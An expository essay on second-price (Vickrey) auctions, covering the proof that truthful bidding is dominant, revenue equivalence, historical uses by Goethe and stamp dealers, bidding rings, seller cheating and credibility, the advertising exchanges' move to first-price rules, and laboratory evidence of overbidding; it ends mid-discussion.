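# Second-price auctions and bidding over many rounds with a limited budget

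## Sealed bids, private values and the second-price rule

In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that under this rule each bidder does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others bid. Much later work on auctions builds on this paper, including work on those for online advertising, where one buyer may bid thousands of times out of a single budget.

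### Four auctions for one piano

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all want the same second-hand piano. In hundreds of dollars, it is worth 10 to Ada, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cleo. They want to play it, not resell it, so each knows their own figure and would not change it after learning the others'. This figure is called a private value, written v. The winner's payoff is v minus the price. A loser pays nothing and gets a payoff of zero.

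Klemperer's (1999) survey *Auction Theory* describes four standard ways to run the sale. The familiar one is the ascending or English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains. Cleo drops out at 5 and Ben at 8. Ada would have gone to 10, though nobody learns this. She gets the piano for 8, or slightly more if the auctioneer requires a minimum step between bids, and her payoff is 2.

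The second-price auction reaches the same result with written bids. The envelopes contain 10, 8 and 5, so Ada wins and pays 8. She has no reason to write a different number, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays.

A first-price auction also uses envelopes, but the winner pays their own bid. If Ada bids her full value of 10, she gains nothing by winning, so she has to shade, or bid below her value. How far she shades depends on what she expects Ben and Cleo to bid. Vickrey solved a simple version in which every value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common ceiling, all the bidders know this, and they care only about their average gain. With N bidders, each then bids (N−1)/N of their value. For three bidders that is two-thirds, so Ada, Ben and Cleo bid 6.67, 5.33 and 3.33. Ada wins, pays 6.67 and gains 3.33.

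The descending auction, also called the Dutch auction after the flower markets of the Netherlands, starts at a price nobody would pay and lowers it until someone calls out and takes the item at that price. On the same assumptions, Ada calls out at 6.67, before the price falls to the 5.33 at which Ben would have called.

The seller collects 8 under two of the formats and 6.67 under the other two, but that gap depends on these three particular values. If 10 is the highest value, the other two are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and the larger of two such draws averages 6.67. Ada's first-price bid is therefore what she would pay, on average, in a second-price auction. If Ben had valued the piano at 5 and Cleo at 4, the seller would have collected more under the first-price rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic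 Sciences* (2020) gives the general result that all four formats bring in the same average revenue when bidders are indifferent to risk and draw their private values independently from the same distribution.

### Strategies and outcomes

A strategy here is a rule that turns a value, v, into a bid, b. Truthful bidding is the strategy b = v. A strategy is weakly dominant if it never does worse than any alternative, whatever the other bidders do, and sometimes does better. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant in a second-price auction with private values.

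In a first-price auction, no strategy is best regardless of what the others bid. A lower bid means a lower price but a smaller chance of winning, and the right balance depends on the other bids. If Ada knew that neither rival would ever bid more than 3, she would do better to bid a little over 3 than 6.67. Theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per bidder, such that nobody can gain by changing their own while the others keep theirs. It is an equilibrium for all three bidders to follow the two-thirds rule, so the rule is good advice for Ada provided that Ben and Cleo follow it too.

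An allocation is efficient when the item goes to the bidder who values it most, in this case Ada. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction guarantees this, but a first-price auction can fail to achieve it when the bidders have different beliefs about each other. Suppose Ada thinks Ben has little money and bids 6, while Ben expects a high bid from Ada and bids 7. Ben wins the piano even though Ada values it more.

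The seller can also set a reserve price, a minimum below which the piano is not for sale. Under the second-price rule, a reserve works like one more bid. With a reserve of 9, Ada pays 9 instead of 8. With a reserve of 11, the piano goes unsold, which is inefficient if the seller has no use for it.

### Why the formats pair off

Before a descending auction, Ada can choose the price at which she will call out. As the price falls, she learns only that nobody has called yet. Her chosen price matters only in that case, so she has no reason to change it. Her choice and its consequences are therefore the same as in a first-price sealed-bid auction. Klemperer explains that this equivalence holds for any kind of value.

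The ascending auction and the second-price auction are equivalent under narrower conditions. In an ascending auction, bidders see one another quit. If the three were bidding for drilling rights over an oil field, Cleo's early exit would suggest that Cleo's geologists had found little oil, and Ada would lower her own estimate before deciding how long to stay in. In a sealed auction, she would have to bid without that information. With private values, Ada learns nothing about her own value from another bidder's exit, so "stay in until 10" and "write 10" are equivalent. With only two bidders, they are equivalent even when values are not private, because the first exit ends the auction.

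Private values are a convenient assumption, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls Vickrey's version, in which one bidder's value gives no information about another's, rare in practice and inappropriate wherever resale matters. The assumption nearly fits pianos bought for playing. It fits paintings much less well, because part of what a buyer pays for is what the next buyer will think of the painting.

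### The problem Vickrey was working on

Vickrey came to the second-price rule from a question about monopoly. Abba Lerner, in *The Economics of Control* (1944), had proposed that the state practise "counterspeculation" in markets with too few buyers or sellers. Milton Friedman's review, *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947), explains that the government would guarantee to buy unlimited amounts at a fixed price from sellers who would otherwise be monopolists, or to sell unlimited amounts at a fixed price to buyers with equivalent power. A seller who can always get the fixed price has no reason to hold goods back. Friedman thought Lerner "quite sanguine" about officials' ability to work out the right price.

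Vickrey started from the problem that the agency has to learn much of what it needs to know from buyers and sellers, who gain by misleading it. To encourage honest reports, he proposed that the agency pay a seller, for each unit supplied, the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had stopped at that unit. What a seller receives then depends on everyone else's reports, and a seller who misstates their own costs can lose by it and cannot gain. The scheme works in theory but is very expensive, because the agency pays sellers more than it collects from buyers. It also gives firms an incentive to merge. Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify it in full.

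Finding a suitable price is easier with a single indivisible item, because it need not be exact. Any price between 8 and 10 gives Ada the piano, and an ascending auction stops at the bottom of that range on its own. But many construction contracts, property sales and security issues were awarded by sealed tender at the winner's own bid price. This is equivalent to a descending auction and carries the same risk that the award does not go to the bidder who values it most. Vickrey asked what sealed procedure would reproduce the result of an ascending auction, and found that it was to award the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid.

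The second-price rule also makes bidding easier. Bidders need only work out what the item is worth to them, "at a considerable saving in mental strain", whereas in a first-price auction they also have to study the market and guess at rivals' plans.

Vickrey also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid, but rejected it because everyone would have a motive to bid above their value and would again have to guess what the others will do. In the piano example, if all three bid truthfully, the winner pays 5. Ben, who values the piano at 8, could instead bid 11, win, pay 5 and gain 3.

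### Goethe and the stamp dealers

Sellers had used second-price auctions before Vickrey described them, but he gave no sign of knowing this, and for decades economists credited him with the invention.

In January 1797 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg. *Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) reconstructs the terms from the letters. Goethe left a sealed note of his demand with a go-between, Counsel Böttiger. If Vieweg offered less, the note would go back unopened and the talks would end. If Vieweg offered more, he would pay the sum in the note. This is the second-price rule with one buyer and a hidden reserve. Goethe never explained the scheme, but Moldovanu and Tietzel think he wanted to find out what a publisher believed his work was worth. A take-it-or-leave-it price would have earned him as much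 but told him less about that value. The scheme failed because Böttiger told Vieweg by letter that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or. This came to 1,000 talers, exactly the sum in the note, and Vieweg offered that amount.

Stamp collecting has the longer tradition of second-price sales, which Lucking-Reiley (2000) traced through old sale catalogues in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*. By the 1870s, New York dealers were accepting postal bids from collectors who could not attend an auction, and raising those bids in the room only as far as needed to win. In 1893, Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, held a sale with postal bids only and sold each lot at 1 to 10 cents above the second-highest bid. William P. Brown of New York did the same in 1897 and gave customers an example. If the offers for a lot are $1.60, $2 and $10, and Brown's own offer to buy is $1.50, the $10 bidder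 gets it for $2.10. From the 1930s on, most postal stamp sales worked this way. Herbert Trenchard, who owns nearly 100,000 stamp catalogues, estimated that at least several hundred firms had held such sales before Vickrey published.

Outside the stamp trade the rule stayed rare. One reason is that the seller opens the envelopes and, as Vickrey had seen, could dishonestly add a late bid just under the top one to raise the price. Vickrey suggested that a trusted third party hold and certify the bids, but the stamp dealers had no such arrangement. Jeff Purser, who ran stamp auctions in the 1980s, told Lucking-Reiley that he had billed a loyal elderly customer the full amount of every bid because a bank loan was due. Purser's wife agreed to go along only if the next catalogue promised the second-highest price "unless we need the money". Purser redid the invoices and left the business. Bidders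 who expect to be cheated will bid less than the item is worth to them, and Trenchard kept his postal bids on the cautious side.

### Where the rule runs now

eBay probably runs the largest public version of the second-price auction. A bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and according to eBay's *Automatic bidding* help page, the site raises their bid in set steps, only as far as needed to keep the lead and never past their limit. In 1998, Lucking-Reiley entered a limit of $800 for some used software and got it for $550. eBay's auctions aren't quite sealed, because bidders learn when they have been outbid and can then raise their limits.

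Advertising exchanges adopted the second-price rule on a far bigger scale and later dropped it. An exchange auctions space on a web page or in an app to advertisers, usually as the page loads. Google's exchange used the rule for its real-time bidders. According to Bigler (2019), *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager*, publishers saw the gap between the highest bids and the prices they received, and raised their reserve prices to close it. To an advertiser this looks much like the stamp dealer's trick, though it is within the rules, and Bigler conceded that over time it erodes trust in the second-price format. Google said it switched to first-price auctions to make sales simpler and more transparent. Other exchanges had begun to switch in 2017, and AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* called Google the last major exchange to do so. According to Google's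 release notes, all of its exchange traffic was first-price by December 2019.

The change did not affect Google's search and YouTube auctions. Search engines sell several positions on a page at once, using an extension of the second-price rule under which truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. Governments have sold foreign exchange, and companies have bought back their own shares, using other versions of the rule for many identical units.

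OpenAI recently adopted a second-price rule for advertisements in ChatGPT. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" for choosing which advertisement a user sees. Advertisers set a maximum bid, and since May 2026 they have been able to bid per click. By the end of August 2026, tens of thousands of advertisers were buying ads, and ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

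Unlike Ada, who wants one piano, these advertisers bid in many auctions on a limited budget. Suppose an advertiser has a budget B of 200 for T = 100 auctions, so its target spend per auction, B/T, is 2. Each win is worth 10 to it, and the winner pays the highest competing bid, p. In an auction where p is 8, truthful bidding wins and gains 2. But 25 such wins use up the whole budget, and the advertiser then misses an auction near the end of the day where p is 3 and winning would have gained 7. What should it bid in a single auction, and what should it bid in the hundredth, when the money is running out?

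## Why bidding one's value is best in a single auction, and what the argument assumes

In a single auction the advertiser should bid 10, which is what a win is worth to it, and Ada should bid 10 for the piano. The proof works for any value of p, the highest competing bid, so it needs no probabilities. If Ada's bid is above p, she wins, pays p and gains v − p. If her bid is below p, she pays nothing and gains nothing. For a given p, then, her bid only determines which of these two payoffs she gets.

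### The proof, case by case

Suppose p is below v, say 8. Ada gains 2 if she wins, whether she bids 8.01, 10 or 50, but a bid under 8 loses her the piano. Now suppose p is above v, say 12. She gains nothing if she bids under 12, and she loses 2 if she bids over 12, because she pays 12 for a piano worth 10. If p is exactly 10, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

The table shows Ada's payoff from an underbid of 7, a truthful bid of 10 and an overbid of 13.

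| Highest competing bid, p | Ada bids 7 | Ada bids 10 | Ada bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 7 or 13 never gives her a better result than bidding 10, and each does worse in one row. The same is true of any other bid. If p falls between that bid and 10, she misses a profitable purchase if she bid below 10, or makes a losing one if she bid above it. Truthful bidding is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid ever does better and each does worse for some values of p.

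Vickrey gave the argument in two sentences. Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) illustrate it with a graph of payoff against bid. The payoff is zero for bids below p, the highest competing bid, and v − p for bids above it, where v is the bidder's value. The jump at p goes up if p is below v and down if p is above v, so a bid of v always gets the higher payoff.

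The argument depends on the fact that Ada's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. It is as if she will be offered the piano at a price she cannot influence and has to say beforehand which prices she would accept. Ausubel and Milgrom observe in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that only a truthful bidder can be sure of winning exactly when the price is one they are willing to pay.

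Ada's attitude to risk doesn't matter, because truthful bidding gives her the best available payoff for each p separately. The proof does assume that each bidder cares only about their own payoff. If Ben bids 9.90 instead of 8, he raises the price Ada pays by 1.90 at no cost to himself, provided he is right that she will bid more than 9.90. Spite is therefore a reason to overbid, though people in experiments often overbid without any obvious wish to hurt a rival.

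### Why the third-highest bid is the wrong price

Under a third-price rule, p still decides whether a bidder wins, but the winner pays the next bid below p. So Ben, who values the piano at 8, could gain 3 by bidding 11 against rival bids of 10 and 5. But if his rivals bid 10 and 9, he wins, pays 9 and loses 1, which Vickrey called a Pyrrhic victory. Bidding 8 gets him zero in both cases. Whether 11 is better than 8 depends on how likely each pair of rival bids is.

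With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the same maximum, everyone bids twice their value in equilibrium. Ada bids 20, Ben 16 and Cleo 10, so Ada wins, pays Cleo's bid of 10 and gains nothing. If Cleo had valued the piano at 6, Ada would have paid 12, more than the piano is worth to her, and regretted winning.

Vickrey showed that when two identical pianos are for sale and nobody wants more than one, both winners should pay the highest rejected bid, which is the third-highest overall. No winner's bid can affect this price, so bidding one's value is still best. But if a bidder wants both pianos, bidding one's value may not be best. Suppose a school values one piano at 10 and a second at 7, while two other buyers value one piano each at 6 and 4. If everyone bids truthfully, the school wins both pianos at 6 each and gains 5. If the school instead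 bids 10 for one and nothing for the other, it wins one piano at 4 and gains 6, because its bid for the second piano no longer raises the price of the first.

### What the seller collects

Vickrey argued that the first-price and second-price rules bring the seller the same revenue on average. Under the second-price rule, a seller who receives a top bid of 10 may collect only 8, but under the first-price rule bidders bid below their values by just enough, on average, to cancel the difference. His simple case of uniformly distributed values, here from 0 to 1, shows how.

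Take three bidders under the first-price rule, and suppose two of them bid two-thirds of their values. The third has value v and can bid as if her value were some other number, z, by writing 2z/3. She wins if both rivals have values below z, which happens with probability z². Her average gain is

z² × (v − 2z/3).

The derivative of this expression with respect to z is 2z(v − z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v. So she does best at z = v, bidding two-thirds of her own value as the others do. With N bidders, z² becomes z to the power N − 1, two-thirds becomes (N−1)/N, and the maximum is still at z = v.

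In a second-price auction where her two rivals bid truthfully, she again wins with probability z² if she bids z. When she wins, both rival values lie between 0 and z, and she pays the larger, which averages 2z/3. Her average gain is therefore the same expression as before. The third-price rule also gives this expression if she bids 2z and her rivals bid double their values, because the smaller rival value averages z/3 when she wins, and she pays twice that. So at every value she might have, the three auctions give her the same chance of winning and the same average payment.

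The seller's average price must then also be the same. N values scattered at random between 0 and 1 divide the interval into N + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the highest value averages N/(N+1) and the second-highest averages (N−1)/(N+1). Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the second-highest value, so the average price is (N−1)/(N+1). Under the first-price rule, the winner pays (N−1)/N of the highest value, so the average price is (N−1)/N × N/(N+1), which is also (N−1)/(N+1). This average is 0.5 with three bidders and 0.8 with nine.

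Prices vary much more from auction to auction under the second-price rule. If the highest of three values is 0.9, a first-price seller always collects 0.6. A second-price seller collects the second-highest value, which could be anything up to 0.9 and averages 0.6. Vickrey calculated that, with N bidders, the variance of the price is 2N/(N−1) times as large under the second-price rule, and the variance of the winner's gain is N² times as large. With three bidders, these ratios are three and nine. He concluded that people who dislike risk might slightly prefer the first-price result, though he had calculated the bids by assuming that bidders were indifferent to risk.

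The revenue equivalence theorem also applies beyond the four standard formats. It assumes that bidders are indifferent to risk and that their private values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Under these conditions, all auctions bring in the same average revenue if they have an equilibrium in which the item always goes to the bidder who values it most and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing. A bidder with a given value also pays the same on average in all of these auctions.

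The reason is that a bidder's average gain must grow with their value at a rate equal to their probability of winning. If Ada's value rises by a small amount and she keeps the same bid, she gains that extra amount each time she wins. Her probability of winning depends only on who gets the item, and her average gain starts from zero at the lowest value, so the payment rule cannot change her average gain or what she pays on average.

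If one of the conditions is removed, first-price and second-price auctions can bring in different average revenue. Vickrey analyzed a case in which everyone knows that one bidder's value is a, while the other's is uniform between 0 and 1. The second-price auction brings in a − a²/2 on average. The first-price auction brings in more than this if a is above about 0.43 and less if it is below. Risk-averse bidders bid closer to their values in a first-price auction to reduce their chance of losing, so it brings in more than a second-price auction.

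With a reserve price, the item also no longer always goes to the bidder with the highest value, because it may go unsold. With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, the seller's average revenue is 1/3 without a reserve. A reserve of 1/2 raises that to 5/12, but the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. Truthful bidding remains dominant as long as the seller sets the reserve beforehand.

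### When the value depends on what others know

The proof assumes that Ada knows v, but oil companies bidding for a tract do not know how much oil is under it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives mineral rights and financial assets as examples of items that are worth roughly the same to every bidder, where bidders differ only in their information about that worth. Economists say such items have common values.

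Suppose a tract is worth V to whoever wins it, and each of five companies has an estimate of V that is off by up to 3 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Each estimate is right on average, but if every company bids its estimate, the company with the highest estimate wins and pays the second-highest. That price averages V + 1, so the winner loses 1 on average. With eleven bidders, the average loss is 2. Winning is evidence that the winner's estimate was too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

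The proof fails at the step that holds v fixed while p varies, because in this auction learning p would change a company's opinion of v. The company can still use the idea behind the proof, which is to find the price at which it would no longer care whether it won. Its exact bid matters only when the highest competing bid is very close to it, so it should bid what the tract would be worth if a rival's estimate were tied with its own for highest. If the companies had no prior reason to favour one value of V over another, an estimate that ties for highest among five would be 1.8 too high on average. If each company subtracts 1.8 from its estimate, the winner pays 0.8 less than V on average.

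This is an equilibrium, but the best amount to subtract depends on what rivals do. If the other four companies bid their raw estimates, the fifth does best by subtracting 2.25. Ausubel and Milgrom note that Vickrey auctions lose their dominant strategy when values are not private. They add that revenue can fall nearly to zero in some common-value models, because second-price equilibria are extremely sensitive to the winner's curse.

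The auction format also begins to affect revenue. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, allowed a bidder's payoff to depend on their own taste, the tastes of others and the quality of the item. In their model, the ascending auction brings in more on average than the second-price auction, which brings in more than the first-price auction if bidders are indifferent to risk. A first-price winner pays a price that depends only on their own estimate. A second-price winner's payment also reflects a rival's estimate, and in an ascending auction the bidders can use everything that earlier exits reveal. The less the price depends on the winner's private information, the less the winner can profit from that information. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* connects this advantage of open bidding to its popularity for rare goods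 such as art.

Milgrom and Weber also found that a seller raises the expected price by making a policy of publishing expert appraisals. This helps defend the second-price rule, because the more everyone knows about an item's quality, the more the remaining differences between bidders are differences of taste, and for those the proof that bidding one's value is best holds. The Academy notes that most real sales involve both taste and uncertainty about quality. A bidder has to correct very little for other people's opinions when buying a second-hand piano, but a lot when buying an oil tract.

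### Rings

Suppose Ada and Ben agree before the sale not to compete. Ben stays at home and Ada bids 10, so the price drops from 8 to Cleo's bid of 5, and the pair can share the 3 they save. Traders call such a group a ring. Ben has no reason to break the agreement at the sale, because he would have to outbid Ada and pay 10 for a piano worth 8 to him.

A ring breaks much more easily in a first-price auction. To get the piano for about 5, Ada has to bid about 5, say 5.10. Ben can then bid 5.20 and gain 2.80 by cheating her. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones, and suggested that this may help explain why sellers often choose sealed first-price bids. With private values, a sealed second-price auction protects a ring against cheating as well as an ascending one does.

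Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, found that second-price rules make collusion much easier even if the ring's chosen winner values the item less than another member does. Suppose all three agree that Cleo should have the piano, so Cleo bids 20 and the other two bid nothing. Cleo gets the piano for free, and Ada cannot profit by outbidding her, since she would have to pay 20. No one can do better given the others' bids, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although a truthful bid would have served Ada at least as well whatever the others bid.

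A ring of colluding bidders that wants the member who values the item most to win has to identify that member, even though members may lie. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, describe a scheme that solves this problem. An outside banker pays every member the same fixed sum in advance, then collects a sealed report from each. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction, and the others bid zero. If that member wins, they pay the seller the auction price and pay the banker any amount by which the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price.

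In a ring of Ada and Ben, Ada pays 5 to the seller and 3 to the banker. She would have paid the same total of 8 without the ring, so she has the same reason to report truthfully as in any second-price auction. Her profit from the ring is the advance payment, which the banker sets to break even on average. Graham and Marshall proved that each member's expected payoff rises with the size of the ring, so for a given reserve price, the best ring includes every bidder.

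Their model follows practices that ring members and auctioneers described to them in interviews. Real rings usually held their private auction, the "knockout", after the public one and divided the gain equally. Equal division attracts people who have no chance of winning but want a share of the money, so rings formed smaller rings inside the larger one. Some agreements were just conversations between strangers at an estate sale. One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring.

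The seller's main defence is a higher reserve price. If the three piano buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 10 and all three are in the ring, the seller in effect faces a single buyer whose value is the highest of the three. The best reserve is then 6.3, compared with 5 when the buyers compete. The ring would pay nothing without a reserve, but with this one it pays 4.7 on average, close to the 5 that competing buyers would pay with no reserve.

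Rings cost the seller money, but bidding one's value is still best for each bidder. Cleo, outside Ada and Ben's ring, does best to bid 5, and Ada does best to bid 10. Vickrey explicitly assumed that bidders do not collude, as did most later theorists. Klemperer (2002) complains that most of the auction literature largely assumes a fixed number of bidders who do not cooperate, and he considers that literature of second-order importance for designing real auctions. The risk of collusion is greater if the same bidders meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat. Bidding software may also arrive at low bids without any agreement.

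### A seller who invents a bid

If the seller lies about the other bids, Ada's own bid can raise the price she pays, and Jeff Purser's stamp customer had no way of checking for this. A bidder who suspects cheating should bid less than their value, by an amount that follows from the revenue calculation. Suppose the three bidders' values are uniform and all three believe there is an even chance that the seller will charge the winner's full bid. In equilibrium, each bids 80% of their value. If they are certain that the seller will cheat, they bid two-thirds of their value, since the sale is then in effect a first-price auction. In both cases the seller's average revenue is the same as an honest seller's. Cheating raises the seller's average revenue only if bidders underestimate how likely it is, so a dishonest seller has a reason to promise honesty.

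Vickrey thought there should be "no real difficulty" in policing the rule. Besides having a trusted party hold the bids, he proposed that the seller show the winner the second-highest bid as evidence that it was genuine. If an official or a company employee ran the sale, he wanted the final terms published so that a bidder whose offer the agent had improperly ignored would find out. He also saw that a bribe could get round this. The agent and Ada could show Ben her bid, pay him to keep quiet and set the price at Cleo's 5. Vickrey conceded that this kind of corruption would be a serious disadvantage of the method if nobody could prevent it.

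*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) formalizes the worry that an auctioneer may cheat. In its model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules safely if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, a bidder who offers $100 in a second-price auction and is charged $99 cannot rule out that a rival bid $99, even if no one did. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

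The sealed second-price auction fails this test because the seller has already seen Ada's bid of 10 and can invent a bid just below it without risk of losing her. The first-price auction passes because Ada knows what she bid and will notice if the bill is different. The ascending auction also passes, provided the seller has set the right reserve price. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 10 and Ben drops out at 8. The auctioneer then knows only that Ada's value is between 8 and 10. An invented bid that pushes the price to 9 has an even chance of driving Ada out, so it yields 4.5 on average, while selling to her at 8 yields 8 for certain. If Ben dropped out below 5, an invented bid would raise the seller's average revenue, so the seller needs to have set the reserve at 5 beforehand.

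Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction cannot collect its bids in a single sealed round, give bidders a dominant strategy and be credible all at once. The first-price auction lacks the dominant strategy, the ascending auction lacks the single round, and the second-price auction lacks credibility. Their proof covers auctions where only the winner pays and bidders' private values are independent and drawn from the same distribution.

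The result depends on private communication, because an auctioneer who has to announce all bids publicly cannot invent any. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if only the seller knows what the item costs them, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is not credible, while an ascending auction can still be.

Honest second-price sellers can reassure bidders. Lucking-Reiley reported that eBay, in its early years, published the losing bidders' maximum bids and e-mail addresses so that a suspicious winner could check them. He also noted that eBay had less to gain from inventing bids than a traditional auction house did. Its commission was 5% or less, so an invented bid that raised a price by $100 would earn it at most $5, while a traditional house taking about 25% would earn about $25. eBay also risked losing hundreds of thousands of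 customers.

### Why the advertising exchanges changed rules

Advertising exchanges lacked this kind of check. In 2017 the trade publication Digiday, which Akbarpour and Li quote, reported that some companies running second-price auctions raised the price floor after the bids had come in. If Ada bids 10 and the company then raises the floor to 9.90, the effect is the same as if it had invented a rival bid of 9.90. According to Digiday, the practice lasted because neither the publisher selling the space nor the advertiser buying it could see all the data on the sale.

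An exchange has to finish its auction in milliseconds, which rules out an ascending auction with many rounds. It has to choose between giving buyers a dominant strategy and giving them a price they can check. Between 2017 and 2019 the exchanges chose the checkable price, and Bigler's remark about eroding trust suggests why. As a result, advertisers who could once have bid their value now have to estimate what rivals will bid and shade their bids accordingly.

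Credibility cannot be the full explanation, however. Google kept second-price rules for search advertisements and OpenAI adopted them for ChatGPT, although advertisers in those auctions cannot inspect rival bids either. One difference is that Google and OpenAI sell space in their own products, while an exchange sells other companies' space, often through several intermediaries. An advertiser who gets an odd bill from an exchange will find it harder to work out who is responsible.

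### Why the rule stayed rare

Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, asked why sellers seldom used second-price auctions despite their attractive properties. Their explanation was fear of cheating and, above all, bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values to people they would deal with afterwards. Suppose a builder with costs of 10 million bids that amount for a contract, wins as the lowest bidder and receives the second-lowest bid of 12 million. If the bids become public, the builder's suppliers and workers know there is 2 million to bargain over. The builder would have done better to hide its costs by bidding higher. The stamp collector Herbert Trenchard similarly worried that a very high postal bid might lead the dealer to re-examine the lot, discover what Trenchard had noticed and withdraw it from sale.

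Ausubel and Milgrom put more weight on what happens when a seller has several different items. The general form of Vickrey's rule charges each winner the loss that its presence imposes on the other bidders. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. One company will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others will each pay $2 billion for one licence. The two single-licence companies win. If either had stayed away, the other bidders would still have got $2 billion of value from the licences, the same as they get now, so each winner pays zero. If only one of the single-licence companies had bid, the government would have collected $2 billion, so adding the second one reduces its revenue to zero.

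The same rule lets bidders who should lose win by raising their bids together. If the two smaller companies valued a licence at only $0.5 billion each, they should lose, but if both bid $2 billion, they each win a licence and again pay nothing. One company could do this alone by bidding under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom consider the possibility of very low revenue reason enough to reject the rule in most practical uses. They also prove that none of these problems arises if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, so that a higher price for one licence never reduces demand for another. This condition always holds when there is only one item.

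For a single item, the remaining weaknesses are bidding rings, dishonest sellers and privacy. Ausubel and Milgrom consider privacy the least fundamental of these, because modern encryption can prove who won and at what price without revealing the bids. But they also report public anger at sales of government assets in which the winners paid far less than they had bid. The revenue equivalence theorem does little to help an official explain such a price.

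How rare the second-price rule is depends on what counts as using it. Rothkopf and colleagues and Ausubel and Milgrom were writing about strict sealed second-price auctions, which Scientific American agrees have hardly spread beyond stamps. Lucking-Reiley found several hundred stamp firms using them, a small tradition that economists had overlooked. The idea of paying the runner-up's price is much more widespread, because eBay's automatic bidding and search engines' advertising auctions both adapt it.

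The proof also assumes that the bidder can pay any price up to v and that nothing later depends on this auction. The second assumption fails for the builder who worries about suppliers. Both fail for the advertiser with 200 to spend over 100 auctions, since each purchase leaves less money for later auctions.

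## How people bid in second-price auctions

In laboratory second-price auctions, most people bid more than the item is worth to them. Before each auction, Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, gave business and economics students at the University of Houston a new private value picked at random between $0 and $28.30. The winner earned that value minus the second-highest bid. With five bidders, 67.2% of bids were above value, 27.0% were within five cents of it and 5.7% were below. With ten bidders, 57.9% were above value.

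The students bid for real money. Each began with $10 to cover losses, took home the final balance and got another $4 for taking part. Anyone whose balance fell below zero had to stop. Earnings averaged a little over $24 for a session of just under two hours.

The students did respond to the payment rule. With five bidders, 92% of bids were below value under the first-price rule and almost 90% were above value under the third-price rule, as theory predicts. Under the second-price rule, students' bids rose almost exactly dollar for dollar with their values, but were about a dollar above them. With ten bidders, average revenue did not differ significantly among the three rules, which fits revenue equivalence. With five, the first-price rule raised the most revenue, as expected if bidders dislike risk.

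### A mistake that costs little

Even with practice, only 2 of the 21 students settled on truthful bidding, meaning that they bid their exact value in at least the last five auctions of a series. Kagel and Levin also found no sign that students switched to truthful bidding for good after losing money.

Losses were also rare. With five bidders, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so any one bidder lost money in only 5% of auctions. Suppose a student with a value of $20 bids $21 against four rivals who bid truthfully. The extra dollar changes the result only if the highest rival bid falls between $20 and $21. This happens in about one auction in 19, and the student then loses about 50 cents. Overbidding therefore costs the student less than three cents per auction on average, compared with an average gain of about a dollar from bidding $20. In the other 18 auctions, the higher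 bid changes neither who wins nor the price the student pays, so the student may well conclude that bidding high is harmless.

Larger penalties seem to bring bids closer to values. *Auctions*, a survey of later experiments by Kagel and Levin (2008), describes one by Cooper and Fang in which people overbid less after an overbid had cost them money, though such losses were infrequent. Shogren, Parkhurst and McIntosh paid people by their rank after 20 auctions, with $120 for first place, $80 for second and $5 for each of the bottom three. The average gap between bid and value was 0.96, compared with 6.28 under ordinary payment. A few enormous bids probably inflated the 6.28, since values went no higher than 20 and bids under ordinary payment were extremely scattered.

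Experience outside the laboratory did not produce truthful bidding either. Garratt, Walker and Wooders recruited people who regularly traded Morgan silver dollars on eBay and gave them values in the range those coins sell for. Only 21.2% of their bids were truthful. Their mistakes were different, though, with 41.3% of bids below value and 37.5% above. People who had sold on eBay bid below value about half the time, while those who had only bought were more likely to bid above it. The survey suggests that sellers bid low out of habit, since dealers have to buy coins for less than the resale price.

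*Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), an experiment in which bidders paid to enter, still found overbidding in every version of the auction.

### Spite, the thrill of winning, or confusion

In ascending auctions, bidders overbid for a few rounds and then learn to quit at their value. This is hard to explain if people overbid in second-price auctions because they enjoy winning or dislike letting a rival win cheaply, since both motives should be just as strong in an ascending auction. Either explanation would require the motive to be stronger under sealed bids, for example because winning that way is more enjoyable.

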